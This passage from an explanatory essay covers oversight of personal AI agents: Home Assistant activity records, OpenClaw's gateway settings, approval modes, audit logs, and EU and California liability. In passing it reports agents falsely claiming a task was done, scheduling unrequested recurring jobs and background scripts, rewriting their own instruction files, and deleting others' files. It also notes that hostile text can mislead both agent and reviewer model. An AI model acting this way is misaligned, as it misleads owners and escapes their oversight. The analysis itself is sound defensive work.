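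The record can also be wrong about a device's actual state. Home Assistant marks some states as assumptions, and an owner testing a rule can set a lamp's state to "on" without affecting the lamp. Someone may still have to check directly, as Chris did when Ash claimed to have deleted an email.

### Requests that pass through a language model

When the partner asks for light, the language model chooses a tool and the tool turns on the lamp. According to Home Assistant's developer documentation, the tool receives the context of the request, along with separate fields for the conversation agent that handled it and the device the person used. The context itself has no field for the agent or the device, so it can identify the partner's account but can't show that a model chose the action. The documentation doesn't specify whether Activity uses the separate fields. If it doesn't, the Activity entry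 could look the same as if the partner had tapped the lamp in the app.

The difference matters when the model misunderstands a request. Suppose the partner asked for the hall light and the model also turned on the nursery light. Both changes would be recorded under the partner's account, which might suggest that the partner had asked for both. To separate the request from the model's interpretation, the owner would need the request's exact words and a list of the model's tool calls.

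A similar problem arises when an automation uses a model to make a decision, which Home Assistant also allows. If the motion rule used a model to determine whether the hall was dark enough, Activity would correctly show the motion rule, but the model would have made the decision. The trace might contain the model's output, but not a reliable account of why the model produced it.

Outside agents can connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of offering tools to language models. According to Home Assistant's *Model Context Protocol*, an app such as ChatGPT or Claude connects when someone logs in with a Home Assistant account. In an earlier version of that documentation, *Model Context Protocol Server*, the user instead creates a long-lived access token in their account profile and gives it to the app. With either method, the agent acts through a person's account unless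 the owner sets up another one.

In an older copy of Home Assistant's source code, an outside agent's session takes its context from the web request that opened it. The request's account probably becomes the `user_id`, so a lamp the agent turned on would appear under the name of the person who created the agent's token. If two agents shared the token, the context would not distinguish them from each other or from that person. The code creates the context once per session. If the tools reuse it, a lamp switched on at 23:10 and a heater switched on at 02:00 would have the same `id`, even if the agent had unrelated reasons for each. The current version may work differently.

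Giving each agent its own account would largely solve the problem of shared names. According to Home Assistant's *Activity*, users can filter changes by cause, and changes from an account not linked to a person appear under "Integrations" (the connectors to outside devices and services). The owner could then tell the agent's actions from her own.

By default, however, the main MCP address requires an administrator account because it offers every available set of tools. One of these sets lets an agent perform any action in Home Assistant, including adding custom entries to Activity, the record that the owner uses to check on the agent. The owner can instead limit the agent to a set called Device control, which reaches only the devices she has made available to voice assistants and doesn't need an administrator account.

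She also has to check which address the agent uses. Home Assistant's read-only option applies only to the main address, not to the separate one for device control. An agent using the device-control address could therefore still switch lamps after the owner turned on read-only access.

Home Assistant does not record what happens inside other systems that send it commands. If an OpenClaw agent turned on the lamp, Activity might show the agent's account, but only OpenClaw's records could show whether a heartbeat, a cron job or a message had prompted the agent.

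### Rules that people misread

An owner can have a complete record and still misunderstand what a rule does. Human-factors researchers studied this problem before language-model assistants became common. Brackenbury and others (2019) examined how users interpret bugs in trigger-action rules, and Yarosh and Zave (2017) studied people's mental models of features that interact. Home Assistant's troubleshooting guide covers many specific misunderstandings. It shows which mistakes the developers thought worth explaining, but it isn't a study and gives no error rates.

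One misconception is that a rule applies for as long as something is true. A trigger reacts only to a change. Suppose someone is moving around in the hall at 23:00 when the schedule turns the lamp off. The sensor was already detecting motion, so nothing has changed and the motion rule doesn't start. The person stays in the dark until the sensor clears and then detects movement again. An owner who reads the rule as "the lamp is on while someone is there" would probably think it was broken.

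Conditions cause a similar mistake because Home Assistant checks them only once, just after the trigger. If the lamp may come on only after sunset and someone enters the hall five minutes before, the lamp stays off even if that person is still there when the sun sets.

Waiting periods make tracing harder still. Suppose the motion rule turns the lamp on, waits ten minutes and turns it off. In the default mode, Home Assistant ignores new motion during the wait, so the lamp goes out after ten minutes even if someone is still in the hall. In Restart mode, each new movement starts the ten minutes again. If Home Assistant itself restarts during the wait, for example to install an update, it drops the rest of the run and the lamp stays on. An owner trying to find out why would see no entry in Activity for the missed switch-off.

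Free-text instructions remove some of these difficulties, since an owner can write that the lamp should be on while someone is there. But a model may interpret her sentence differently from one time to the next. A fixed rule does the same thing under the same conditions, so even if it surprises her, she can learn how it works.

### Checking for conflicts in advance

Another advantage of fixed rules is that an owner or a program can compare them before they run, because the trigger, conditions, action and target are written in separate fields. To check the lamp, the owner could open its "Related" list, which shows the automations, scripts and scenes that use it. She would then look for pairs with opposite actions and check whether one could undo the other at the wrong time.

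The motion rule and the schedule are such a pair. If someone walks through the hall at 23:05, the motion rule turns the lamp back on five minutes after the schedule turned it off. The owner might try to fix this by limiting the motion rule to times before 23:00. That would work until midnight, but 00:30 is also "before 23:00", so the lamp would start coming on again. A program could find this mistake by testing the condition for each of the day's 1,440 minutes. Limiting the rule to between 06:00 and 23:00 avoids the mistake.

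Home Assistant checks that an automation is valid when the owner saves it, and it can check handwritten configuration for syntax errors. Neither check would flag this pair, because each rule is valid on its own. The owner or another program still has to compare their effects.

Even for fixed rules, such a comparison can't include a schedule in the lamp maker's app unless someone adds it, and it can't determine which conflicts are unwanted. The partner's request at 23:10 contradicts the schedule, but overriding the schedule when someone needs light is a good use of an assistant.

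Now suppose the owner tells the assistant to "keep the hall dark at night, but don't let anyone trip". The instruction has no defined trigger, so the model has to determine what counts as night and when someone might trip. A program can't list every case in which the instruction would conflict with the motion rule. The owner could test the instruction in several situations or use another model to check for contradictions. Both would probably catch some problems, but passing these checks wouldn't guarantee the same result in a new situation or with a different model.

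She can still check in advance which devices the assistant's tools can reach, because that limit doesn't depend on how the model interprets her sentence.

Often the assistant should instead turn her wish into an ordinary automation and show it to her before saving it. The model then interprets her sentence only once. She can compare the resulting rule with the others, and each run leaves a trace. The rule will be less flexible than the sentence, so people will still need a way to ask for light at 23:10. Because Home Assistant's records don't identify a rule's author, she should note in the automation's description that the assistant wrote it and include what she asked for.

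## One place to see and change settings: OpenClaw's gateway

A Home Assistant owner can often trace what changed a lamp because most changes to it pass through one program that records them. OpenClaw's gateway has a similar position, since it runs the schedules, holds the settings and routes the messages. This makes it the obvious candidate for a single control point from which the owner can oversee everything the assistant does.

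A single control point has to offer four things:

- **A complete list** shows everything that can make the assistant act, whoever created it.
- **One route for changes** means that the owner and the agent both submit changes to software that can check, refuse and record them.
- **One stop** ends the current work and keeps new work from starting.
- **One history** shows what changed, when, who or what changed it, and at whose request.

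In the autumn 2026 versions of OpenClaw, the gateway's strongest feature is its route for making changes, at least to settings. It lists most scheduled work, but its stop function and history have large gaps.

### The list of automations

The owner can list jobs by typing `openclaw automations list` or opening the Automations page in the Control UI. Other commands show a job's definition and past runs, according to OpenClaw's *Automations*. OpenClaw's August release notes, *v2026.8.1* (2026), describe the Control UI as the most complete place to search, edit, run, pause and remove jobs. The Control UI now shows heartbeats too.

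After two fixes in the August release, jobs that the agent creates appear under the person who started the conversation, and automation runs appear in their creator's activity. The release notes give each fix a single line, but they suggest that owners who looked for jobs under their own name had been missing some.

The change makes a forgotten job easier to find, but the name beside it can mislead. Suppose an owner asks for a summary of her mail and the agent creates a job that repeats the summary every weekday. The job could appear under her name whether she asked for the schedule, agreed to it, or never knew about it.

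The agent is supposed to get her agreement first, but according to OpenClaw, that behavior comes from the agent's prompt, so it depends on the model following instructions. The agent then immediately runs the new job as a test and removes it if the test fails. The developers thought creating the job enabled was safer than leaving it disabled until someone approved it, because the scheduler does not supervise disabled jobs.

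Later releases do not appear to have changed how OpenClaw attributes jobs. Releasebot's *OpenClaw Release Notes* (2026) lists two fixes for scheduled jobs in version 2026.11.3, released on 10 November, but no new options and nothing about who created a job. A maintenance release from the same day, for owners who had stayed on the September version, keeps certain background memory jobs disabled after someone has stopped them or they have failed. This fix is more worrying because it implies that the software had been turning some of them back on, so a job could have been running that neither the owner nor the agent had restarted.

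The list is also limited to the gateway's scheduler. OpenClaw has a separate documentation page for standing intents, which start work in response to an event. Other programs can also start the agent through webhooks (web addresses that accept their requests). An owner who wants to know everything that could start her agent has to check standing intents and webhooks too.

### How a settings change works

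Programs that change settings through the gateway, including the Control UI, follow a fixed procedure. OpenClaw's *Config RPC (programmatic updates)* describes these steps:

1. The program reads the current settings and receives a hash with them. A hash is a short code calculated from the contents, and in practice any edit produces a different one.
2. The program submits its change together with that hash. It can send a patch, which changes only the settings it names, or replace the whole configuration.
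3. The gateway compares the submitted hash with the current one. If someone has changed the settings in the meantime, the two differ and the gateway rejects the change.
4. The gateway validates the result. A misspelled setting or a value of the wrong type fails here.
5. The gateway saves the change and applies it. After a patch, it returns a list of changed paths. A path is the address of a setting within the file, such as `gateway.port`.

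The list of paths contains no values, so a program can report that a password changed without revealing it. The owner can also use the list to check whether a request changed more than she intended.

The gateway may save a change to the file but fail to put it into effect. Sending the same patch again may then do nothing, because the file already contains the change. In that case the error message includes recovery steps for the program, such as restarting the gateway. An owner who looks only at the file could believe that a new restriction is in force when it isn't.

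The gateway also rejects any patch that would remove entries from a list, unless the request names that exact list as one to shorten. Without this safeguard, a program with an incomplete copy of the settings could remove half the people from the list of those allowed to message the agent just by sending its copy back.

### When the owner and the agent edit at once

Suppose the settings allow Anna and Ben to message the agent. The owner opens the list in the Control UI to remove Ben. Meanwhile, her partner asks the agent to add Carla.

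| Time | What happens | People on the saved list | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | The owner opens the settings | Anna, Ben | H1 |
| 10:02 | The gateway applies the agent's request | Anna, Ben, Carla | H2 |
| 10:03 | The owner removes Ben on her screen and saves, still with H1 | Anna, Ben, Carla | H2 |
| 10:04 | The owner reloads, sees Carla, removes Ben and saves with H2 | Anna, Carla | H3 |

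At 10:03 the gateway rejects the owner's change because H1 is out of date. Without that check, it would have saved a list containing only Anna, and Carla would have lost her access without anyone deciding to remove her. The safeguard for lists would not have helped, because the owner did mean to shorten the list. The owner also learns from the rejection that something else has changed the settings, which she might otherwise have missed.

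The opposite order is more dangerous. If the owner removed Ben first and the agent then saved an older copy of the list with Carla added, Ben would regain access. The hash would prevent this too if the agent's request included one, but OpenClaw's description of the agent's route mentions validation and not the hash, so that protection may not apply here.

Direct edits bypass the check. If the owner had opened `openclaw.json` in a text editor at 10:00 and saved it at 10:03, she would have overwritten the agent's change, unless her editor warned her. The gateway would have registered only a valid new file. According to OpenClaw, the gateway does record such edits afterwards in a change history, including those made while it was off, which it detects at the next start.

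The gateway doesn't compare hashes for instruction files, and the change history doesn't cover them. If the agent adds a rule to `SOUL.md` while the owner has the file open, her next save can erase it. The agent can also erase a rule she added by rewriting the file from an older copy.

### Who approves the agent's changes

In spring 2026, the agent could change settings through its own tool. GitLab's *GHSA-cwj3-vqpp-pmxr* (2026) reports that the developers maintained their list of protected settings by hand, and that the list was out of date with the software until they fixed the fault in version 2026.4.23.

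OpenClaw's September documentation shows that the agent's settings tool could no longer write settings. For most lasting changes to the installation, the agent has to submit a typed operation, a request of a fixed kind such as "change this setting", "create an agent" or "install this plugin". A separate built-in setup agent carries it out. These requests are easier to check and record than free edits to a file, though "change this setting" covers many possible changes.

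The typed operations don't cover some of the changes that caused trouble in earlier cases. The agent creates scheduled jobs with a separate tool and edits instruction and memory files with ordinary file tools. OpenClaw's *Tool and agent permissions* recommends denying the scheduling tool to any agent that handles untrusted content, because scheduled jobs keep running after the conversation ends.

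Whether anyone has to approve a typed operation depends on the permission mode of the session in which the agent is working. OpenClaw's *Session permission modes* describes four:

| Mode | Files the agent's tools can reach | Who reviews commands | A lasting change through the setup agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Can read the session's folder | Nobody, because the gateway refuses all commands | Needs human approval |
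| Guarded | Can read and write in the session's folder | A human, except for commands already on an allowlist | Needs human approval |
| Workspace | Can read and write in the session's folder | A language model, which can allow, deny or ask a human | Needs human approval |
| Full | Unrestricted, unless a sandbox or other limit applies | Nobody | Takes effect without a prompt |

If the owner has set no limits and no sandbox, the default is full access. According to the documentation, OpenClaw applies permitted changes without a prompt under full access, even when that access is only the default. An owner who installs OpenClaw and leaves these settings alone will therefore never have to approve a settings change that the agent requests through the setup agent.

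If she sets `autoApproveChanges` to false, a human has to approve these requests even in full-access mode. But the setting covers only these requests. An agent with unrestricted file access could probably still edit `openclaw.json` directly, and the change history would record the edit only afterwards. To prevent that too, she needs a sandbox or file permissions that keep the agent out of the gateway's folder.

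In a restricted run, the gateway holds the change until someone approves or denies it. Some chat apps show a card with the buttons "Allow once" and "Deny". In others, the owner types `/approve`, the request's identifier and the decision. A plain "yes" in the chat doesn't count. This is inconvenient, but in a busy conversation "yes" could answer another question. Only an owner named in the settings can approve, unless the chat channel has its own list of approvers.

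If no one approves a request within ten minutes, as may happen when a job proposes a change overnight, it expires and the settings stay as they were. The gateway then notifies the agent that the change was not applied, which should make the agent less likely to falsely report success, as Ash did with the deleted email. Stopping the run also cancels the request, and approving it later has no effect.

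### What the trust rule requires of the owner

OpenClaw bases its permissions on one trust boundary per gateway, which separates people who may give the system orders from people who may not. According to OpenClaw's *Security trust model*, a gateway is meant for one person or for a team whose members trust each other. Anyone who can message an agent with tools shares the agent's powers, and the owner should treat anyone who can edit the gateway's files as a trusted operator.

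In the example with Ben and Carla, the partner was using the gateway as intended. The developers do not promise to protect the owner and her partner from each other's requests. If the two of them disagreed about who may message the assistant, they would need separate gateways, preferably under separate operating-system accounts or on separate machines.

The rule works only if the owner knows who can reach the agent and has thought about whether she trusts each person with everything the agent can do. She also has to know that a shared folder or a remote login can give someone the gateway's files. These are reasonable demands on a system administrator, but many people who install a personal assistant have never had to think this way. Pirch and colleagues tested four systems of this kind, including OpenClaw, and concluded that running them securely requires detailed knowledge of the system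 and careful configuration.

The rule treats a person who can edit the gateway's files as a trusted operator, but it is hard to apply to the agent itself. With the default settings, the agent can run commands without approval and can probably edit those files. These defaults conflict with the same document's advice to "assume the model can be manipulated" and to limit the damage this could do, so an owner who follows that advice has to change them.

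The developers also close security reports about hostile text persuading an agent, unless the attack gets around a permission rule, a login or a sandbox. This is a sensible definition of a software bug, since no update can make a model impossible to persuade, but it means the owner has to switch on the most important limits herself.

### Stopping the assistant and reading its history

The gateway has no single action that stops everything the assistant has set in motion, as Yue's incident showed. Since the August release, removing or disabling a scheduled job does at least stop a run already in progress, which the owner previously had to find and cancel separately.

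Switching a session to a stricter mode mainly affects what the agent does next. The gateway cancels pending approvals and applies the new limits to later tool calls. It doesn't undo completed changes, and in OpenClaw's own runtime it doesn't stop background processes that have already started. If Ash's owner had switched the agent to read-only after "Setup Complete!", the two scripts would have kept running.

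Information about past settings is split between two records. The change history covers the settings file and operations by the setup agent, and it keeps the latest 50,000 entries in each of two categories. Like the list returned after a patch, entries for settings-file edits contain the changed paths but not the values. In the example, the owner could learn that the list of allowed people changed at 10:02, but she would need an older copy of the file to see who had been on it.

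The second record is an activity ledger, which shows when an agent ran, which tools it used and how each action ended. OpenClaw's *Audit history* explains that the ledger never stores messages, commands or file names. Queries return only entries from the last 30 days. The gateway can also lose entries if it crashes or its queue fills up, and the developers warn that "absence of a row proves nothing".

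Recording who was behind a run is a separate feature that is off by default, according to OpenClaw's *Audit records*. Turning it on doesn't add these details to earlier runs. Even when it is on, the gateway records a run as unattributed if the owner connects with a shared password and no personal profile. This may not matter to someone who lives alone, but a household that shares one password could not use the record to tell which member was behind a run.

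Neither record would have resolved the dispute over Rathbun's `SOUL.md`. If the agent had added "Don't stand down", the ledger might have shown when it used a file-writing tool, but not which file it changed or what it wrote. If the owner had typed the rule in a text editor, the ledger would probably have had no entry. But a missing entry would not have proved that he wrote it, because the ledger can lose entries.

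### One process with most of the power

Critics can argue that a single control point gives an intruder one target. Whoever takes over the gateway gets the settings, the schedules, the chat channels and much of what the agent can reach. Pirch and colleagues compare the software that runs an agent to an operating system's kernel, the core that decides which programs may use which resources. But in all four systems they tested, the code that controlled access to files ran with the same privileges as the code that processed incoming text. A weakness in how the agent handles a message can therefore endanger the control meant to contain the agent. Between November 2025 and May 2026, OpenClaw accumulated more than 100 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities, five of them critical and 41 of high severity.

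This is a good argument for separating powers inside the system, but a weaker one against having a single place to see the settings. An agent with full access already has most of these powers. Spreading the settings across ten places would not remove them, but it would make the settings harder for the owner to review.

One way to separate them is to keep approvals out of the agent's reach. NVIDIA's NemoClaw runs OpenClaw inside a sandbox. NVIDIA's *Which Agent Stack Lets Operators Approve or Deny OpenClaw Network Requests* (2026) explains that the owner can chat with the agent over Telegram, but blocked network requests appear in a separate terminal program, where she can approve or deny them. This is a vendor's account of its own product, and deliberate attacks on NemoClaw still often succeeded in the *AutoRedClaw* tests. The principle is still sound, because a manipulated agent shouldn't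 be able to approve its own requests. OpenClaw applies part of this principle when the owner talks directly to the setup agent. If her reply to a proposal is unclear, the model in the conversation can't treat it as agreement.

A central process can also fail, and the owner then loses the list, the schedules and the chat together. OpenClaw's *v2026.7.1* (2026) mentions improvements for gateways that kept crashing and restarting. In September, OpenClaw's *v2026.9.1* (2026) announced that updates would stop before a known problem could break the restart. One of the November fixes lets the gateway keep running after a storage failure with a queued scheduled job, which implies that such a failure could previously shut down the whole process.

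Owners can prepare for this by making sure they can stop the agent without the gateway, either by revoking its access in the mail account's own settings or by switching off the machine. Keeping a recent copy of the settings and job list somewhere else would let them see what the gateway had been running, even if it never starts again.

### Approvals that nobody reads

Approval fatigue is the tendency to approve requests without reading them when there are too many. Suppose an agent wakes 48 times a day and runs three commands each time. If every command needed approval, the owner would get 144 requests a day, including at night. Reading them at 20 seconds each would take 48 minutes. She would probably stop reading them after a few days, switch to full access, or let the requests expire.

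There seems to be no published measurement of how often OpenClaw owners approve requests without reading them, but the developers evidently take the problem seriously. One fix in the August release is titled "stop cron exec approval spam". In July, OpenClaw's *Permission modes* recommended an automatic mode for coding agents so that fewer commands would need a human decision.

Workspace mode reduces the number of prompts by delegating routine decisions to a language model. After three refusals in a row, the gateway asks a human. Because the reviewer is also a model, text that misleads the agent might mislead the reviewer too. And since a human sees only some of the requests, the owner may never learn about a bad command that the reviewer allowed.

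A better remedy is to ask the owner only about changes that last. Reading a calendar has no lasting effect, but a person added to the list of allowed senders keeps access for months. These requests might come up only a few times a week, so the owner could read each one. Setting `autoApproveChanges` to false comes close to this, but it does not cover new scheduled jobs or edits to instruction files. Those are among the changes owners most often lose track of, so the software should offer the same approval step for them.

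The content of approval requests matters as much as their number. An owner can't judge a command if the agent can change it after she approves it. OpenClaw's *Policy as code* explains that an approval covers the command's exact text, its folder and the contents of the files it uses, and that the gateway refuses to run the command if any of these has changed. The owner still has to understand what she is approving, and a sentence such as "this will run every hour until you delete it" would help most owners more than the exact text of a script.

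### What the gateway cannot list

The hardest objection to answer is that the gateway can show only what it has a record of. Ash's two scripts ran outside its scheduler, and a forwarding rule in a mail account runs on another company's computers. An owner with one convincing list may assume it is complete, and in this respect she may be worse off than an owner who knows she has to look in several places.

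The operating system can list its scheduled jobs and running programs, but it often doesn't show which ones the agent started. *Personal Systems*, an essay on agents as computer users, points out that agents such as Claude Code run under the logged-in user's account, so the system logs their actions as that person's. The same would be true of an OpenClaw agent that shares its owner's account. If she gives the agent its own account, its jobs and processes appear under a separate name and she can review them together. This takes a little work during installation, but it also keeps the agent out of many of her files.

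Restricting tools can reduce what ends up outside the gateway, but only if the owner restricts the right ones. OpenClaw's tool policy filters tools by name, so an agent that is denied the file-writing tool but allowed shell commands can still write files and create scheduled jobs through the shell. To prevent that, the owner has to deny shell access or confine it to a sandbox.

Some owners prefer declarative configuration to the gateway's screens. They describe in text files how the system should be set up, and software makes the system match or reports the differences. If the files are under version control, owners can see each change line by line and return to an earlier state. Docker's agent tool, for example, lets owners set default safety modes in such a file, though Docker warns that the tool's restricted mode is not a security boundary.

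This method worked better when OpenClaw kept its job definitions in a text file. *OpenClaw docs capability audit* (2026), a private copy of the documentation from May, advises owners who use Git to track that file and ignore a second one, which held the state of each run. A database has since replaced both files, and Git can't show readable changes to it. The database is probably more reliable when several processes write at once, but owners have lost a simple way to review what the agent scheduled.

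They can restore some of it with a small program outside the agent's control. Every night it could save the gateway's job list (including disabled jobs), the settings file, the instruction files and the operating system's schedules for the agent's account, then send the owner only the lines that had changed, which on most days would be few. If the agent created a half-hourly mail check one afternoon, the new job would appear in that night's message. The program should remove passwords and keys before saving the copies, and store the copies where the agent can't edit them. It would still miss a filter inside the owner's mail account unless she added that account to its list.

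## Who is liable under European and American law

A nightly copy of the gateway's settings can show what changed, but not who must pay for the damage. The agent can't pay, so an injured person needs a claim against another person or a company, and the kind of loss matters as much as who caused it.

Suppose an owner runs OpenClaw on a home server where her housemate also keeps his family photographs. She tells the agent to stop the disk from filling up. The agent uses a clean-up skill whose instructions recommend removing large files that nobody has opened for a year, and it creates a weekly job that does this across the whole disk. The owner never asked for a recurring job and doesn't know it exists. The job later deletes the photographs, and the housemate has no other copy. A recovery firm charges him €600 and restores about half of them.

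The same owner spends the spring at a cabin and asks the agent to keep her supplied with coffee. The agent uses a shopping skill to create a job that orders a $45 box every two weeks. She goes home in late May and forgets the job. When she returns in December, 14 boxes are waiting on the porch, and she has paid $630 for them.

Besides the owner, three parties had a part in each loss: the framework's developers, the skill's author and the model provider.

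### Software as a product in the European Union

Under product liability law, a manufacturer pays for harm caused by a defective product even if nobody was careless. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) extends this liability to software, whether it runs on the customer's own machine or as an online service, and treats the software's developer as its manufacturer. The Directive covers only products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, so courts have not yet decided how it applies to a self-hosted assistant.

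The housemate would have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused him damage. A product is defective if it is less safe than the public is entitled to expect. Courts must consider how people will foreseeably use it, including some careless use, and whether it can learn after its release. A warning doesn't make an unsafe product safe. According to one of the Directive's recitals, which explain the rules but are not rules themselves, a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behavior should remain liable for the harm this behavior causes.

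Only natural persons can claim, and only for certain losses.

| Loss | Does the Directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| The €600 recovery fee | Yes, if the photographs were purely private |
| The housemate's distress over the half he lost | Only if national law allows compensation for it |
| Photographs he also used for work | No |
| Photographs he can restore from a backup for nothing | Usually not, because he has no material loss |
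| A laptop he used for both work and private life, if the job damaged it | Yes |
| Private photographs that the agent published | Not for the loss of privacy, though data-protection law may apply |
| The money spent on coffee | No, because the loss is purely financial |

The official text of the data rule excludes all data used for professional purposes, and a recital confirms that this includes data with some private use. A housemate who sold prints of his photographs could therefore lose his claim for the files. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) describes the rule as excluding only data used exclusively for professional purposes, but that is the rule for physical property.

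The Directive also removes the €500 threshold for property damage, so smaller losses are now covered, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026). It does not cover damage to someone's reputation, such as the post about Shambaugh might cause, unless that damage leads to medically recognized psychological harm.

### Free software and the framework's developers

The Directive doesn't apply to free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. The activity is commercial if the supplier charges a price or requires personal data for anything beyond improving the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. Putting the code in a public repository does not by itself make the activity commercial. A business can still supply software commercially when it gives it away, and the exemption then doesn't apply.

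The difficult case is a free framework whose developers earn money from something related to it. Another EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, has a similar exception. According to Open Source For You's *EU Clarifies CRA Rules For Non Commercial Open Source*, commercial activity under that law includes offering a paid enterprise edition and using the software to make money from services. A court might find this guidance helpful but would not have to follow it. In *New German Product Liability Regime* (2026), Kociok reads Germany's draft law as exempting open-source software only in genuinely non-commercial contexts.

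If OpenClaw's developers qualify for the exemption, the housemate has no claim against them under the Directive, though he could still try to prove carelessness under national law. If a company sold home servers with OpenClaw already installed, he could claim against that company for a defect in OpenClaw, even though the volunteers who wrote it would remain exempt.

Without the exemption, the dispute would probably be about the default settings. The housemate could argue that software is unsafe if its agent can schedule the repeated deletion of other people's files without anyone's approval. The developers could reply that they tell owners in the documentation to restrict the agent. The housemate has the stronger argument, because the developers know that many owners keep the defaults, and a warning in the documentation doesn't cure a defect. He would still have to persuade a court that the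 public is entitled to expect an approval step. If the next version added one, that alone would not prove the earlier version defective.

A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the product's release. This defense fails if the defect comes from software, or from missing safety updates, within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer keeps control for as long as it can supply updates, which OpenClaw's developers do every few weeks. But owners of self-hosted software decide when to install updates, so the developers would have a stronger defense if they had released a fix that this owner ignored.

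The developers could also try to prove that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. That would be difficult after the Yue incident. The test is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, so their own failure to think of the problem wouldn't help them.

### The skill's author and the model provider

The skill's author might qualify for the same open-source exemption. If not, a court would have to decide whether the skill is a product. The Directive treats software as a product but excludes information, and its recitals give e-books and "the mere source code of software" as examples of what is excluded. A script that deletes files is probably software. A text file that recommends deleting old files looks more like a manual, although a model can act on it immediately. Many skills consist mainly of such text, and the Directive does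 not settle whether it is software or information.

The housemate may also be unable to find the author, who might be known only by a username. If he can't identify a responsible business in the EU, he can ask a commercial distributor of the skill to name one, or to name its own supplier. A distributor that does neither within a month becomes liable. A marketplace that offers free skills without any commercial activity would probably not count as a distributor.

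The framework's developers may be responsible for a skill if they present it as part of their product. The Directive's example is a smart television advertised as including a video app that the buyer has to download from another company. The television's manufacturer and the app's manufacturer are both liable for defects in the app. The framework's developers are not responsible for every skill that works with their software, because they don't consent to a skill merely by making it technically possible to install or by not prohibiting it.

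Commercial model providers have little chance of using the open-source exemption when they sell access to a closed model, even though the model runs on their computers and the owner never receives a copy. The housemate would argue that the model was defective because it turned a request to save space into a plan to delete his files. The provider would answer that a model can't delete anything until someone gives it tools, which the owner and the framework's developers did. I doubt one bad decision would prove that a general-purpose model is defective, but a pattern of similar deletions would be much better evidence.

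If two manufacturers are liable, the housemate can claim the full €600 from either, and they can settle their shares afterwards. The owner's carelessness doesn't reduce what the manufacturers owe the housemate. It would matter if the job had deleted the owner's own photographs, because a court can reduce or refuse compensation when the injured person was partly at fault.

### When the agent has changed the product

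Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then supplies it commercially becomes liable as its manufacturer. Where product safety rules set no threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in the original risk assessment, and also creates or increases a danger. A software update or an AI system's continuous learning can be a substantial modification.

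An agent that rewrites its instruction files might change its own purpose in this way. This wouldn't make a household owner its manufacturer, since she neither sells the assistant nor first puts it to use in a business. A consultant who reconfigures assistants and sells them to clients could count as a manufacturer.

Under the Directive, a modification is within a manufacturer's control if the manufacturer authorizes or consents to it. OpenClaw's default `SOUL.md` invited the agent to change the file, which looks like consent and would weaken any argument by the framework's developers that the agent's edits were not their doing. The developers could answer that they had consented only to small changes of tone, not to anything dangerous. They could also say that they foresaw self-editing, so the modification wasn't substantial, but this could hurt their case by making dangerous edits look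 like a risk of the original design. These arguments rest on the Directive's wording, and a court might see them differently.

The same definition affects software released before the deadline. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* warns that any substantial modification or update after the deadline may bring an older product under the new rules. The recitals support this for substantial modifications but not for routine updates. In a lawsuit over a framework that changes as often as OpenClaw, the parties could spend much of their time arguing about which version was a new product.

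### The AI Act and the owner's own fault

The EU's AI Act places duties on people and companies that supply or use AI systems. Its term for a user with authority over a system is "deployer". Under the provision reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, deployers' obligations do not apply to natural persons who use AI "in the course of a purely personal non-professional activity". An owner who runs an assistant only for her household therefore has no deployer's duties. If the assistant also answered her clients' emails, she might lose this exemption.

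The exemption removes duties only under the Act. It doesn't deal with compensation, and the Act leaves the EU's rules on consumer protection and product safety in place. Alongside the exemption for personal use, the European Commission's *Recital 13* acknowledges that a system may affect people other than its deployer. Similarly, a private driver doesn't need a haulage company's license but still has to pay for damage she causes by driving carelessly.

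National law determines whether the owner was at fault, and the Directive leaves fault-based claims intact. The European Commission had proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to address gaps in the ordinary rules, but withdrew it in the second half of 2025, as Micallef Grimaud (2026) recounts in *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*. He writes that proving an AI malfunction and finding the person responsible under traditional law is complex and depends on the case.

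The housemate would have a reasonable case against the owner. The owner gave the agent power to delete files on a disk that held someone else's property, and she didn't check what it had scheduled. Her best argument is that she asked for something harmless and couldn't have expected the agent to delete his photographs. That would be more convincing if she had restricted the agent to her own folders and a software fault had given it access to his.

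### Which countries have adopted the new rules

A directive requires governments to change their national laws, and until they do, private parties generally can't enforce it against one another. The deadline for the new EU Product Liability Directive is 9 December 2026. On 3 November, Eversheds Sutherland counted only Hungary and Croatia as finished. Another 12 countries had started, and 13, including France and Spain, had reported no significant progress. The finished group omitted Germany, which had published its new law on 27 October, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). Five days before the deadline, Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported that Ireland had not published a draft, although the responsible department had indicated that it would be on time.

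In a country that misses the deadline, the housemate would have to rely on existing national law, which judges should interpret in line with the Directive as far as the wording of that law permits. His result might also differ among countries that have implemented the Directive, even though it is supposed to make the rules uniform. Eversheds Sutherland reports that Finland and Sweden have made it easier for claimants to benefit from a presumption when technical complexity makes a case hard to prove.

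The United Kingdom is considering a similar change. Its Law Commission opened a consultation in October 2026 on treating software and AI systems as products, and Legal 500 expects the final report in late 2027.

### The photographs under California law

In the United States, the housemate would most likely sue for negligence, which is mainly a matter of state law. He would have to show that someone owed him reasonable care, failed to take it, and caused his loss. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* summarizes the state's general rule that people are responsible for injuries they cause by a "want of ordinary care or skill" in managing their property or person, except to the extent that the injured person brought the injury on themselves.

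The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), in effect since 1 January 2026, added *Civil Code section 1714.46*, which bars defendants who developed, modified or used AI from arguing that the AI autonomously caused the harm. The law applies to private owners as well as companies, so Rathbun's owner could not argue in a California court that the agent had acted by itself.

AB 316 doesn't make anyone automatically liable. Defendants can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. Baker Botts, a law firm, calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted". The housemate still has to prove negligence, so the prohibition is narrower than an owner may think from the headline.

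The owner couldn't defend herself by saying that the agent created the job, but she could argue that a reasonable person would not have foreseen that a request to save disk space would lead to the deletion of the photographs. This argument is more plausible the more independently the agent behaved, so the agent's independence may still help her defense indirectly. The argument becomes less convincing as more such deletions are widely reported.

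The other parties would make their own versions of this argument:

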